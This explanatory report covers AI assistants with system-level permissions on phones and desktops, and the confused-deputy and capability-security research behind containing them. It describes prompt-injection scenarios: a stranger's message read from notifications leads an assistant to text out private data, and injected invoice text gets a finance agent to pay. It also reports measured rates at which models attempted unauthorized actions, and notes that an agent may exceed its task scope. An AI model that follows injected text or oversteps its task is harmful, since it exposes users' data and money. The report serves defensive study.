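# AI assistants with system-level permissions: how they cross platform rules and privilege boundaries, and how they are contained

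## What OS-integrated assistants can do, and the rules they sit across

An OS-integrated assistant is an AI assistant that the operating system of a phone or computer allows to act across apps, files or settings in ways an ordinary app may not. When a person speaks or types a task, a language model, an AI system that reads and produces text, works out the steps and carries them out, for example by searching a mailbox, filling a shopping basket or sending a message. Engineers have spent decades building operating systems that stop one program from doing such things to another. An assistant works only because its maker has made exceptions to restrictions that still apply to most other software on the device, and other people may find ways to use those exceptions too.

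By late 2026 these assistants run on ordinary consumer devices, but the phones that support them are mostly new and expensive. Google began letting its assistant Gemini operate other Android apps in March 2026, starting with six apps for rides and food, and by 12 November the number had reached 114 (Siddiqui 2026, *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). On 10 November Google extended the feature to adults in the UK, India and Japan (Rijo 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people*). It had also brought its broader set of system-level features to the Pixel 10 and a first Motorola phone (Thirumalai 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). That set requires at least 12 gigabytes of memory. A related service, Tasks in Gemini, became free in six countries on 17 November (Woodward 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Apple's rebuilt Siri arrived in beta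 on 14 September and can use personal context, recognise what is on the screen and act in apps (iClarified 2026, *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness*). It came with iOS 27, the new iPhone operating system (Christoffel 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). Microsoft was already offering Copilot in 2025 as a companion that would shop, organise notes and act across partner web services (Privacy International, *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*). Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which are personal agents, depend on how much access each user gives them to email, money and other accounts (CBS News, *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*).

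### How an operating system keeps apps apart

The oldest separation is between people who share a computer. Each person has an account, and each file has an owner. The kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and hardware, stops one account's programs from accessing another account's private files.

Android applies the same mechanism to apps. Google's *Application Sandbox* explains that the system assigns every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, so the kernel treats two apps on one phone as two different users. If app A tries to read app B's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails because app A's user ID lacks the privilege. This isolation is called the app's sandbox. To break out of it on a properly configured device, an attacker must generally compromise the kernel. Since Android 8.0, a filter has also restricted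 which requests an app can make to the kernel. Android 9 added separate mandatory access rules for each newer app, which stop a developer from carelessly making the app's files readable to everyone.

Desktop systems traditionally divide permissions less finely. A conventional desktop program runs under the account of the person who launched it and can open most of what that person can open. Two such programs on one laptop may not be isolated from each other.

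Apps on a phone need some access outside their sandboxes, so the system also grants named permissions for resources such as the camera, contacts and location. For sensitive permissions, it shows a consent prompt, a dialog where the user allows or refuses access. The lock screen protects against a different threat, someone other than the owner using the device. The system blocks most content and functions until someone enters the code or passes a face or fingerprint check.

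An assistant that works across apps fits badly into this arrangement. Privacy International gives the example of asking an assistant to book a table at a good tapas restaurant and invite everyone from the book club. The assistant would need a messaging or email app, the calendar, the contacts and perhaps the current location. An ordinary app asks for one or two of these in a context that explains the request, as when the messaging app Signal asks for contacts to find other Signal users. An assistant needs access to all these separate stores of data, for tasks that nobody can list in advance. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, makes the same point about Apple, which had spent years walling off the mail, photos, messages and calendars that its new Siri needs.

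Privacy International also argues that consent prompts add friction, which assistants are marketed as removing. An operating system can force outside developers to keep the prompts, but a company that makes both the system and the assistant may be tempted to drop them. Google's design for operating other apps still includes some prompts, though their timing matters.

### Three routes of action

An assistant can act on an app through functions that the app offers, through the app's screen, or underneath the app, on its files.

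A structured function call runs an action that an app has made available to assistants. Android's version, AppFunctions, came with Android 16. A developer writes a function such as "create event", describes it in ordinary language and adds it to a registry in the operating system. The assistant finds a function that fits the user's request, fills in the details ("next Monday", "6 PM") and runs it on the device. In an example from Google's announcement *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), a user asks Gemini for pictures of a cat. Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app and shows the photos in its own window, and the user can then send them to friends from there. In May 2026 the messaging app KakaoTalk was testing functions for sending messages and starting voice calls, according to Google's *Building for the intelligence system on Android*. Wider access for developers is still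 at an early stage. Diaz (2026), in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*, reported on 28 October that Google had opened sign-ups for a preview.

This route exposes only the functions that each app's developer chose to offer. A photo app, for example, can offer search but not deletion. But an assistant can combine calls to different apps. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a request to find a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the mail app's search function, extracts the ingredients and calls the list app. Neither app has gained access to the other and the sandbox between them is intact, but text that Lisa wrote has moved from the mail app to the list app.

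Simulated input needs no such cooperation. The assistant reads the screen to decide where to tap next, and software sends the app taps, clicks and typing as if a person had made them. Android's framework for this is Computer Control, which works with apps that have no special code for it, according to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*. Only an assistant preinstalled by the phone's manufacturer may use it, according to Google's *Android Computer Control*. Siddiqui tried it on Zomato, an Indian food-delivery app. Gemini opened the app on a virtual screen, navigated out of a dark-mode settings page, searched for the restaurant, and chose the dish and portion size. It added the order to the basket, along with a free dessert, then stopped and asked him to pay.

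This route exposes whatever the app shows its logged-in user, and potentially every button the user could press, without the developer choosing what to expose. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this. It keeps messages unreadable while they travel between phones, but Privacy International points out that Signal displays them in the clear once someone opens the app. Draft wording for Android's consent prompt, published by 9to5Google, warns that the assistant can see and interact with other apps' screen content "even when the apps are in the background". According to Google's documentation, the prompt appears when the framework first interacts with a given app. Once the user agrees, the assistant can carry out multi-step tasks in that app, so the user consents before knowing most of what the assistant will do there.

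Assistants get direct access to files or a command line mainly on desktop computers. A command line is a text interface in which a single typed line can start a program, move a thousand files or change a setting. An assistant with such access can act without using an app's functions or buttons. On a conventional desktop, it can reach whatever the account it runs under can reach, including documents, stored logins, settings and other programs. Unless the assistant's maker adds further limits, this exposes more than any other kind of access.

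Microsoft's Recall shows how much one set of files can hold, although it only stored information and did not act on it. Recall took a snapshot of a Windows PC's screen every few seconds so that users could search for things they had seen. A security analysis of the version Microsoft presented in May 2024, cited by Privacy International, found a database of what the user had viewed, ordered by application. The database still contained messages that the user had deleted from the messaging app. A program that could read the database could therefore read those messages without opening the app. After the criticism, Microsoft turned Recall off by default, encrypted the snapshots and required users to sign in to view them.

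Products combine these routes. According to Sullivan, Apple's new Siri has a coordinating layer that draws on an index of the user's content and the screen's contents, then calls tools that act inside apps.

### Boundaries and policies

Some of the limits discussed here are privilege boundaries, which are access limits that the system enforces technically. Examples include the sandbox between two Android apps and the permission that Android requires of any program that calls AppFunctions. According to the AppFunctions overview, a program without this permission can neither discover the functions nor run them.

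A platform policy is a rule set by a platform, an app or an administrator, whether or not it is technically enforced. Google's list of apps that Gemini may operate is a policy enforced in code. Google's servers send the list to phones, and each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate so that only the official version qualifies. Siddiqui found Zomato and the grocery service Blinkit on the list, but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Android's sandbox treats all four alike, so the difference comes from Google's decision, which it can reverse from its servers.

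The stop before payment is also a policy. McCullough says Google designed Gemini to alert the user before it completes a sensitive task such as a purchase. This gives weaker assurance than a sandbox, unless something outside the model also blocks the payment. The model may fail to follow a rule that exists only in its training or instructions, whereas a kernel denies access to a file even if text the model has read leads it to request that file.

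Unlike malicious software, an assistant usually crosses a boundary using permission it already has. The technical check succeeds, but the assistant ends up using the permission on behalf of someone the user never intended. Computer scientists call a program in that position a confused deputy.

### Who is driving

It therefore matters whose instructions the assistant is following. Usually they are the user's. Users have a strong claim to reach their own data by any route they like, but a weaker claim to override an employer's restrictions on a work laptop or the terms of a shop that forbids automated orders. Another app may also direct the assistant, by passing it a request that uses permissions the app itself lacks. Someone with no access to the device may do the same by writing something that the assistant will read.

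That last possibility is prompt injection, in which an assistant treats text in the content it reads as instructions. A language model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. Sullivan explains that text from an email, a web page or a shared document can reach the model in the same stream as the user's request, and may function as a command although the user never meant it as one. The text's author does not need a kernel flaw or a stolen password. Encryption does not help, since the assistant has legitimate access to the decrypted text.

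The table sets these drivers against the two kinds of limit. Its entries are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Who drives the assistant | At a privilege boundary | At a platform policy |
|---|---|---|
| Its user | Asks it to change a setting that the system reserves for administrators | Asks it to order through an app whose terms forbid automated use |
| Another app | Has it fetch contacts that the app has no permission to read | Has it copy listings from a rival app that bans copying |
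| The author of content it reads | Leads it to send out private data that the sandbox keeps from other apps | Leads it to complete a purchase that the platform reserves for the user's confirmation |

An assistant can also exceed its task without an attacker directing it. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he does not trust the commercial agents with his email or bank details. He warned that other people could take advantage of an agent, or that it could "decide to go beyond the scope" of its task. Limits enforced outside the model apply in either case because they do not depend on why the model chose an action.

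### One phone, one hostile message

Suppose a phone assistant can read notifications, send messages and start a purchase, and its owner had a good reason to grant each permission. A stranger then sends the phone a message written so that a language model might mistake part of it for an instruction. Later, the owner asks the assistant whether anything needs a reply, and it reads the waiting notifications, including the stranger's message.

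The programmer Simon Willison, whom Sullivan cites, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to transmit information. An outsider can trick an assistant that has all three into handing over the private data. On this phone, access to notifications supplies the first two. Notifications contain private information, such as appointments, bank alerts and the first lines of conversations, and anyone who knows the owner's number can add text to them. The ability to send messages supplies the third. Apple's demonstration in June 2026 included the same three elements. Siri took a match schedule from the internet, searched the user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, and prepared an invitation for a group chat.

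If the assistant does follow the stranger's text, few of the phone's defences come into play. The sandbox still keeps apps out of each other's data, but the assistant was reading with permission. The consent prompts appeared when the owner set up the assistant, perhaps weeks ago. The phone is unlocked because the owner is using it. A rule like Gemini's, which requires the user to confirm before paying, may well stop a purchase, but it doesn't stop the assistant from texting the contents of the notifications to the stranger.

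## Capability security and the confused deputy

Computer scientists studied programs that misuse legitimate permissions decades before language models existed. They began with shared computers, where many customers ran programs and stored files on one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing such machines, and AI assistants make two of them harder to follow.

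The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage from an error or attack and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. It is hard to apply to an assistant because the assistant's tasks are open-ended. The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. When an assistant requests to send a message, the operating system can identify the assistant but can't determine whether the owner's words or a stranger's led to the request.

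### Hardy's compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program at fault was a compiler, which translates the code people write into a form a machine can run.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Its engineers had the compiler collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to a file there, STAT.
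2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. Customers had no right to write to it.
4. The compiler could also produce debugging output, and each customer could name the file that would receive it.
5. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name. The compiler passed it to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
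6. The operating system saw that the compiler had a license for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The access check passed because the compiler had the right to write to BILL, although the customer did not. The compiler was running with authority from two sources, the customer who had started it and the license, and either was enough to open a file. The license was intended for statistics and the customer's authority for debugging output, but the compiler had no way to tell the operating system which one a given request relied on.

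Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the name BILL, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The debugging code was correct when written but became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a license for a different purpose. The same can happen to an assistant that summarises notifications, once an update lets it send messages.

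Tymshare's engineers eventually added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files had their own permission mechanisms.

### Names, lists and capabilities

Most systems keep an access control list for each resource, recording who may use it and how. A program names the resource it wants, and the system looks for the program's user on the list. The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The system doesn't look up the holder's identity, because holding the capability is sufficient. A program can't forge one by guessing a number, since the system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data.

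Access lists and capabilities can both be described by a table with a row for each user, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. Access lists store the table by column and capabilities store it by row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this picture, which makes the two look equivalent, leaves out how a program refers to a resource. In a list system the program uses a name, such as a file name, which anyone can learn and pass on without having any right to the file. The right comes from a separate source, and the system combines it with the name when the request arrives. In Hardy's case the customer supplied the name and Tymshare supplied the right.

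Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. A Unix program that opens a file presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Android's named permissions similarly attach to an app and apply whenever it makes a protected request, regardless of what prompted the request.

If a file's name and the right to access it are combined in a capability, Hardy's customer can't carry out the attack. The customer must give the compiler a capability for the file that will receive the debugging output, and a customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL doesn't have one for that file. The compiler holds its own capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. Someone with legitimate access to another file in SYSX can still pass a capability for that file, so the fix doesn't block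 the uses that Hardy wanted to preserve.

The program must still use its capabilities sensibly. Miller and colleagues compare capabilities to keys. A program that tries every key on the ring until a door opens is as easy to confuse as before, so it must remember what each key is for. They concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

### Revocation and confinement

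Saltzer and Schroeder described the main drawbacks of capabilities in 1975. If Doe gives Smith a capability for a file and then realises the file is confidential, Doe can't delete the capability from Smith's storage. Smith may also have passed copies to other people, and Doe has no easy way to find out who they are. With an access list, Doe could see who has access and remove names.

The standard way to revoke access in a capability system is a method David Redell described in 1974. Doe gives Smith a capability for a forwarder, an intermediate object that passes requests on to the file, and keeps control of the forwarder. When Doe switches it off, Smith's capability still exists, but neither it nor any copies Smith gave away can be used to reach the file. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this method handled revocation if people used it systematically, but helped only slightly in controlling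 or tracing the spread of copies.

Confinement is the problem of letting a borrowed program work on private data without letting it release the data. W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that capability systems could not solve this problem. In his example, a program with low clearance stores its capability to write to a low-security file where a high-clearance program can read it. The second program then uses the capability to copy secrets into the low-security file. Miller and colleagues replied that this attack works only if capabilities can go wherever data can go. Nearly all capability systems control the two separately, and in those systems one program can pass a capability to another only if it already holds a capability for the recipient. If no chain of such connections links two programs, no capability can pass between them. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal verification that systems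 with these separate controls can enforce confinement.

Some security specialists were unpersuaded by *Capability Myths Demolished*. In a mailing-list message of the same name, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. Gutmann (2015), in the same discussion, said that carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost anything. Leichter's complaint is partly fair about revocation, because a forwarder helps only if someone thought to create one. It doesn't affect the argument about the billing file, which needs only the basic property that a name carries its right. Hardy reported that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists and performed excellently, though his company sold them.

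### What a formal definition catches

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, restated the confused deputy for agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy arises when an agent carrying out a user's request accesses a target for which

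(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, for administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its own access to show the employee data they aren't allowed to see. The same pattern between two apps on a phone is called permission re-delegation. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem almost identically and states explicitly that the user's request causes the deputy to use the privilege.

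The definition suggests a repair, which is to let the agent use only the rights that it and its user both hold:

effective rights = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent).

This blocks the salary request, because the employee has no right to access the database. It would also have protected Tymshare's billing records. But if applied to everything the compiler did, it would have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, since customers had no right to write to STAT. Both 2026 definitions, read literally, count that harmless write as a case of the confused deputy. A program with duties of its own therefore needs some authority outside the intersection, and a way to indicate when it is using that authority.

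Prompt injection defeats the repair completely. On the phone that received the hostile message, the owner and the assistant are both allowed to send messages, so the intersection of their rights includes sending messages. The check therefore passes even when a stranger's text leads the assistant to send the notifications elsewhere.

| Attempted action | Does the user hold the right? | Does the program? | Intersection | Correct outcome |
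|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sends debugging output to BILL | No | Yes | Refuses | Refuse |
| The compiler writes statistics to STAT | No | Yes | Refuses | Allow |
| An employee asks an agent for all salaries | No | Yes | Refuses | Refuse |
| An owner has an assistant text a friend | Yes | Yes | Allows | Allow |
| A stranger's text has the assistant send out notifications | Yes | Yes | Allows | Refuse |

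The last two rows list the same rights but need opposite outcomes, so no rule based only on the rights of the user and the program can distinguish them.

Siu and colleagues accordingly define injection through outside content as a different violation, in which the instruction behind an action came from a source the system has not authenticated and the action doesn't serve the user's task. Other researchers use "confused deputy" for this case too. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to any agent manipulated by injected content into using legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. The two usages agree if the stranger who wrote the injected text counts as the person making the request, because the stranger has no right to send messages from the owner's phone. The system could then correctly refuse the action by intersecting the assistant's rights with the stranger's, but only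 if it knew that the stranger's text caused the action.

### When a model picks its targets from text

Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate item with a fixed meaning, but a language model has to work out its targets from text that mixes the owner's request with a stranger's message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one of three differences from the older problem, since the hostile request arrives inside an email or document instead of as an explicit call. The other two are that the model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt's wording, and that authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

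One part of the older theory applies unchanged to AI assistants. If an assistant has no capability for payments and can't obtain one, no text can make it pay, however easily the model is misled. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a document, the assistant could run with only the capability to read that document.

The benefit shrinks as the task grows. An owner who says "send Anna the photos from Saturday" gives the assistant names but no capabilities. The assistant must use its own access to the contacts and the gallery to find the right Anna and the right photos, so the names and the permission to act on them again come from different places. It also holds several permissions at once and chooses among them based on text, which Miller and colleagues warned about.

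*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) shows formally that capabilities prevent only some confused deputy attacks. It defines a small programming language with exact rules and considers an attacker who wants to alter some protected item. A program counts as free of confused deputies if, for every such item, either the attacker cannot change its final value or the attacker could have written that value directly. Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker must supply the reference, as Hardy's customer did, but not those in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

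In one of their short counterexamples, a trusted program copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location, much as a web server might pass a visitor's text into a database. In another, the program writes either 41 or 42 depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. The attacker neither writes to the protected location nor supplies the number, but still decides which number is written. An assistant gives a stranger the same kind of control when it accepts or declines a meeting because of a sentence in the stranger's email.

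Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities stop every such attack if the trusted code never starts with a reference to anything the attacker wants to alter and never finds one in memory. They call this restriction extremely strong. A phone assistant that met it could not use its own authority to send messages or edit the calendar, which are tasks people want it to do.

Long tasks create a further difficulty because an agent may pass work to other agents that have their own rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026)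 treats such a step as invalid. It fixes a set of rights, C₀, when the user makes the request, and requires every later step to work within a subset of those rights. For the summary, C₀ includes the right to read invoices but not to pay them, so the second agent's right to pay doesn't help the attacker. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, C₀ would include payment, and a fraudulent invoice could still exploit it.

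### Offering a tool and authorizing its use

Many developers limit an agent by choosing which tools to offer it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating, where "capability" means only that a tool is available to the agent, not that the agent holds an unforgeable reference in Hardy's sense. A gate determines whether an agent can issue refunds at all, but not whether it may issue a particular refund, for a given amount, to a given account. The paper calls that second decision per-call authorization, which amounts to complete mediation applied to each action a model attempts.

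Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three kits that developers use to connect models to tools: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three restricted which tools or actions a model could use. By default, none checked the values the model supplied against an authorization policy before running the tool. They might check that an account number was correctly formatted, but that would not stop a payment to a thief's account. Developers can add an authorization check themselves. The audit did not cover Siri, Gemini or any other OS-integrated assistant, so it doesn't show whether phone makers' own code has the same default.

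In a demonstration on simulated payment tools, Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output so that it always proposed redirecting a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code carried out the change. With a program called ScopeGate between the model and the tool, the same proposal failed because the attacker's account was not on a list of verified accounts.

ScopeGate contains no language model. It checks that its policy covers the tool, that restricted values are on their permitted lists, that any amount of money is within the limit, and that any safeguard the policy requires against repeated execution is present. It refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error. The person running the system must write the policy from sources the model can't influence. If the model compiled the list of verified accounts, the text that corrupted the payment could also corrupt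 the list.

In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set. It also refused all 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model that received the reasons for each refusal and adapted over 40 rounds. In a separate check, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared set had earlier shown that a prototype accepted a payment amount that was not a number. Mellafe Zuvic fixed this flaw and presents the results as evidence that ScopeGate resists those attacks and that attacker, but does not claim that it is impossible to bypass.

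A merchant can list in advance the accounts that should receive its money, but a phone owner can't list everyone an assistant might someday message. Limiting recipients to the owner's contacts would still let injected text cause the assistant to send private material to the wrong contact. Even a message to the correct recipient may contain a bank alert that the assistant read a minute earlier. Checking each call against permitted values doesn't show where those values came from.

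### Following the information

Unlike the other methods, information-flow control labels data by source, carries the labels along as programs copy and combine the data, and uses them to restrict what the data may influence and where it may go. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early version as putting strings on information. Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but should not be able to pass them to a company that compiles mailing lists. ADEPT, a system of the period, tracked the secrecy level of everything a program had read in creating a file and gave the file the highest of those levels.

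Labels can protect the phone in two ways. If the stranger's message is labeled untrusted, a rule can prevent untrusted text from causing the assistant to send anything. If the notifications are labeled private, a rule can keep their contents from reaching anyone the owner hasn't approved. Either rule would stop the theft, even though the owner and the assistant both have the right to send messages.

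Rajani and colleagues proved that the first kind of rule can prevent the attacks that capabilities miss. In their language, each value carries a label that reflects the least trusted party to have influenced it, and the system refuses to write a value to a protected location if the value's label is too low. Tracking only direct copying still misses the program that chooses between 41 and 42. If the system also tracks the influence of such choices, it prevents every confused deputy in the language without the severe restrictions that capabilities needed, but it requires more computation.

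Labels also block harmless work. If the stranger was a neighbour asking when the party starts, a useful reply has to depend on the neighbour's message, so a strict rule would block it. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark a piece of code as endorsed, meaning that it is intended to act on someone else's input and must limit the effect. In their version of Hardy's case, the compiler may let a customer's program affect the bill, because a longer program costs more, but only through a calculation that the compiler controls. For secrecy, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a person to decide before sensitive information moved to a less protected place, and they considered how to arrange this an open research topic.

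Labelling is difficult with a language model. In an ordinary program, engineers can trace which values went into a result. A model's output may depend on anything it has read, so the cautious assumption is that it depends on everything it has read. One untrusted email then lowers the label on everything the assistant does next. More precise labelling would require what Siu and colleagues call an instruction attribution function, which identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for a given action. They present this as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

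Even with perfect attribution, someone has to decide which choices may depend on outside text. Siu and colleagues consider an assistant ordering ingredients from a recipe page. The assistant should accept the page's instruction to bake at 350°F. If the page also names a payment card, they say that using the card violates security, although paying by card does serve the task. But their combined formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. Because the formula already requires every action to serve the task, its source test never rejects anything else, and the card would be accepted unless another rule blocked it. One fix is to label each detail of a purchase separately, requiring the card to come from the user but allowing the ingredients to come from the page. This applies Hardy's remedy to the one detail that needs it, since the user supplies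 the card as a capability and naming a card on a web page gives no right to charge it.

### What a proof can promise

A proof about a design can show that an outcome is impossible if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions can be demanding. Rajani and colleagues' results apply to programs in their small language and don't cover an operating system that leaks information through an unlabelled route. Saltzer and Schroeder gave examples of such routes, such as a confined program that signals to an outsider by varying how heavily it uses the machine's memory. They also noted that security is a negative requirement, since showing that nobody can misuse a system requires its designers to have anticipated every threat. Concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the rest of the system.

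A proof also cannot show how often failures occur, because that depends on what attackers write, how models respond and which permissions people grant. Mellafe Zuvic reports measurements from 27 models that read hostile text presented as a necessary part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the unauthorized action in 18.9 per cent of trials on average, and twelve cheaper models in 60.3 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 100 per cent. The tools were simulated, so these rates don't measure how many real accounts have been robbed. A correctly built gate would refuse a forbidden payment whichever of these models attempted it.

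## Studies of borrowed permissions on phones and desktops

Researchers were measuring confused deputies on phones and computers more than a decade before language models could operate these devices. They studied ordinary apps, screen readers and simple voice controls. These programs run fixed code, so researchers could often trace how one program's request led to an action that only another program had permission to take.

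### Android apps that lend their permissions

Android apps run in separate sandboxes, but they can request services from one another by sending messages through the operating system. For example, a shopping app can open a barcode scanner this way. Permission re-delegation occurs when an app that has a permission performs the protected action for an app that lacks it. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) give the example of an app that has permission to send texts and lets other apps call its function for sending them. When an app without that permission calls the function, Android sends the text because it checks only the permissions of the app that makes the final request.

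The team examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in Google's store and the 100 most popular paid ones. Each Android app includes a manifest, a file that lists its permissions and the components that other apps may contact. The team counted an app as at risk if it had sensitive permissions and at least one background component open to any caller. By this measure, 320 apps, or 37 per cent, were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

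The 37 per cent figure measures only exposure, because a component may be open to every app without leading to any protected action, and a manifest doesn't show whether the app checks its callers while it runs. Felt and colleagues looked for such checks in 50 randomly chosen apps with open components, and found only one app that used a check to protect them.

For the core apps, the researchers also used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Their tool took apart each at-risk app's code, mapped which functions called which, and searched for a path from an open component to a protected action. The researchers then built tests to see whether an app without permission could cause the action. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five apps, present on every Android 2.2 phone. All the attacks worked in the background, with nothing on the screen to alert the user.

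In the Settings app, the buttons for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite location worked by sending a message to another part of the app, which accepted that message from any sender. An app without the relevant permissions could therefore switch all three on or off. Any app could also make the Desk Clock start an endless alarm. The Phone app silenced an incoming call when it received a message meant to come only from the operating system, and the Music app's playback service had similar flaws. The researchers notified Google's Android team, which confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. Android 2.2 has long been obsolete.

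The count of five vulnerable apps is a minimum because the tool couldn't follow some common code structures, Google's documentation of permissions was incomplete, and the researchers tested only actions whose effects they could verify. They built no attacks on the 856 apps from the store, so the study doesn't show what share of them were actually vulnerable. It also contains no evidence of how often attackers used such flaws.

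A smaller check suggests that many of the openings were accidental. The team manually reviewed 20 apps chosen at random from the 872. Five offered services to other apps on purpose and four did so by accident, with one app in both groups. One developer had evidently copied part of a manifest from another app. Another app accepted update files from any app on the phone, although its developer seems to have expected them only from the company's website.

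### Cutting a deputy down to its caller's rights

Felt and colleagues proposed a defence called IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication, the technical name for messages between running programs. It reduces an app's permissions whenever a less privileged app contacts it. If a requester R sends a message to a deputy D at time t, the deputy's permissions become

Pₜ(D) = Pₜ₋₁(D) ∩ Pₜ₋₁(R),

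which are the permissions that both apps held just before. The requester's own permissions don't change. Suppose a barcode scanner may use the camera and the internet, and an app that may use the internet and the phone's location calls it. The scanner is left with the internet only, and the operating system refuses when it tries to use the camera. An attacker gains nothing by sending the request through a chain of other apps, because each step can only remove permissions.

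This is the intersection repair from the previous section, with the requesting app in the user's place. When a request would reduce a deputy's permissions, IPC Inspection starts a separate copy of the deputy with the reduced set. The copy the user is working with keeps its full permissions, so the deputy's own legitimate work isn't blocked. Some apps, such as a music player, can't run in duplicate. Their permissions shrink with each message from a less privileged app and aren't restored until they exit, so their developers would need to refuse such messages.

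The team rejected capabilities because a careless developer could still write a deputy that used its own capability instead of the caller's. Tracking data inside every app would have added more than tenfold overhead, and labels would have spread until the system refused too much. IPC Inspection monitors only the messages between apps, so it doesn't depend on the deputy's developer to take precautions. Browsers had already adopted a narrow version of the same idea. Firefox, Safari and Chrome prompted the user again before giving an embedded website the device's location, even if the user had allowed that site before.

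A prototype of IPC Inspection on Android 2.2 blocked every attack the team had built, but the design would have disrupted some ordinary apps unless they requested more permissions. Beer Cloud, which found bars that served a given beer, had no camera permission and used a popular scanner app to read the barcode. It would have needed the camera permission under IPC Inspection, even though the scanner already asked the user before scanning. ScrobbleDroid, which posted the songs a person had played to a website, would have needed four more permissions to contact the Music app, although the playback service it contacted did not use all of them. The researchers proposed a prompt that would let the user grant the access temporarily, but did not build it.

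IPC Inspection also does not stop an app from sharing private data it has legitimately obtained. It stops a deputy from fetching the phone's location for an unprivileged caller, but an app that already has the location can still pass it on. Of 142 protected Android functions that the team classified, 84 performed actions and 58 returned data.

The other deliberate gap, which matters more for assistants, is that a requester keeps all its permissions when a deputy replies, even if the deputy has fewer. Felt and colleagues recognised that a malicious reply could mislead the requester but judged such attacks uncommon. Closing the gap would have broken Beer Cloud, which needed its location permission after the scanner had replied. An OS-integrated assistant receives much of what it reads as replies. If it searched a mailbox and the mail app returned a stranger's message, IPC Inspection would leave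 the assistant with all its permissions.

*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) also addresses attacks in which two apps cooperate. One might have permission to read contacts and the other to use the internet, so together they can do what the user allowed neither to do alone. Such apps can bypass Android's official messaging system by leaving data in a shared file or opening a network connection inside the phone, so the researchers' framework monitors all three channels. It borrows from Quire, an earlier system that recorded the chain of apps behind each request but left developers to check it. In the newer framework, the operating system checks the chain, and kernel rules, which the system can adjust while the phone is running, cover files and local connections.

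Bugiel and colleagues evaluated the framework on known attacks of both kinds, which provides little evidence about how it would handle attacks that nobody had yet devised. A monitor like theirs could detect an assistant reading from the mail app and then writing to the messaging app, but not whether the mail caused the message.

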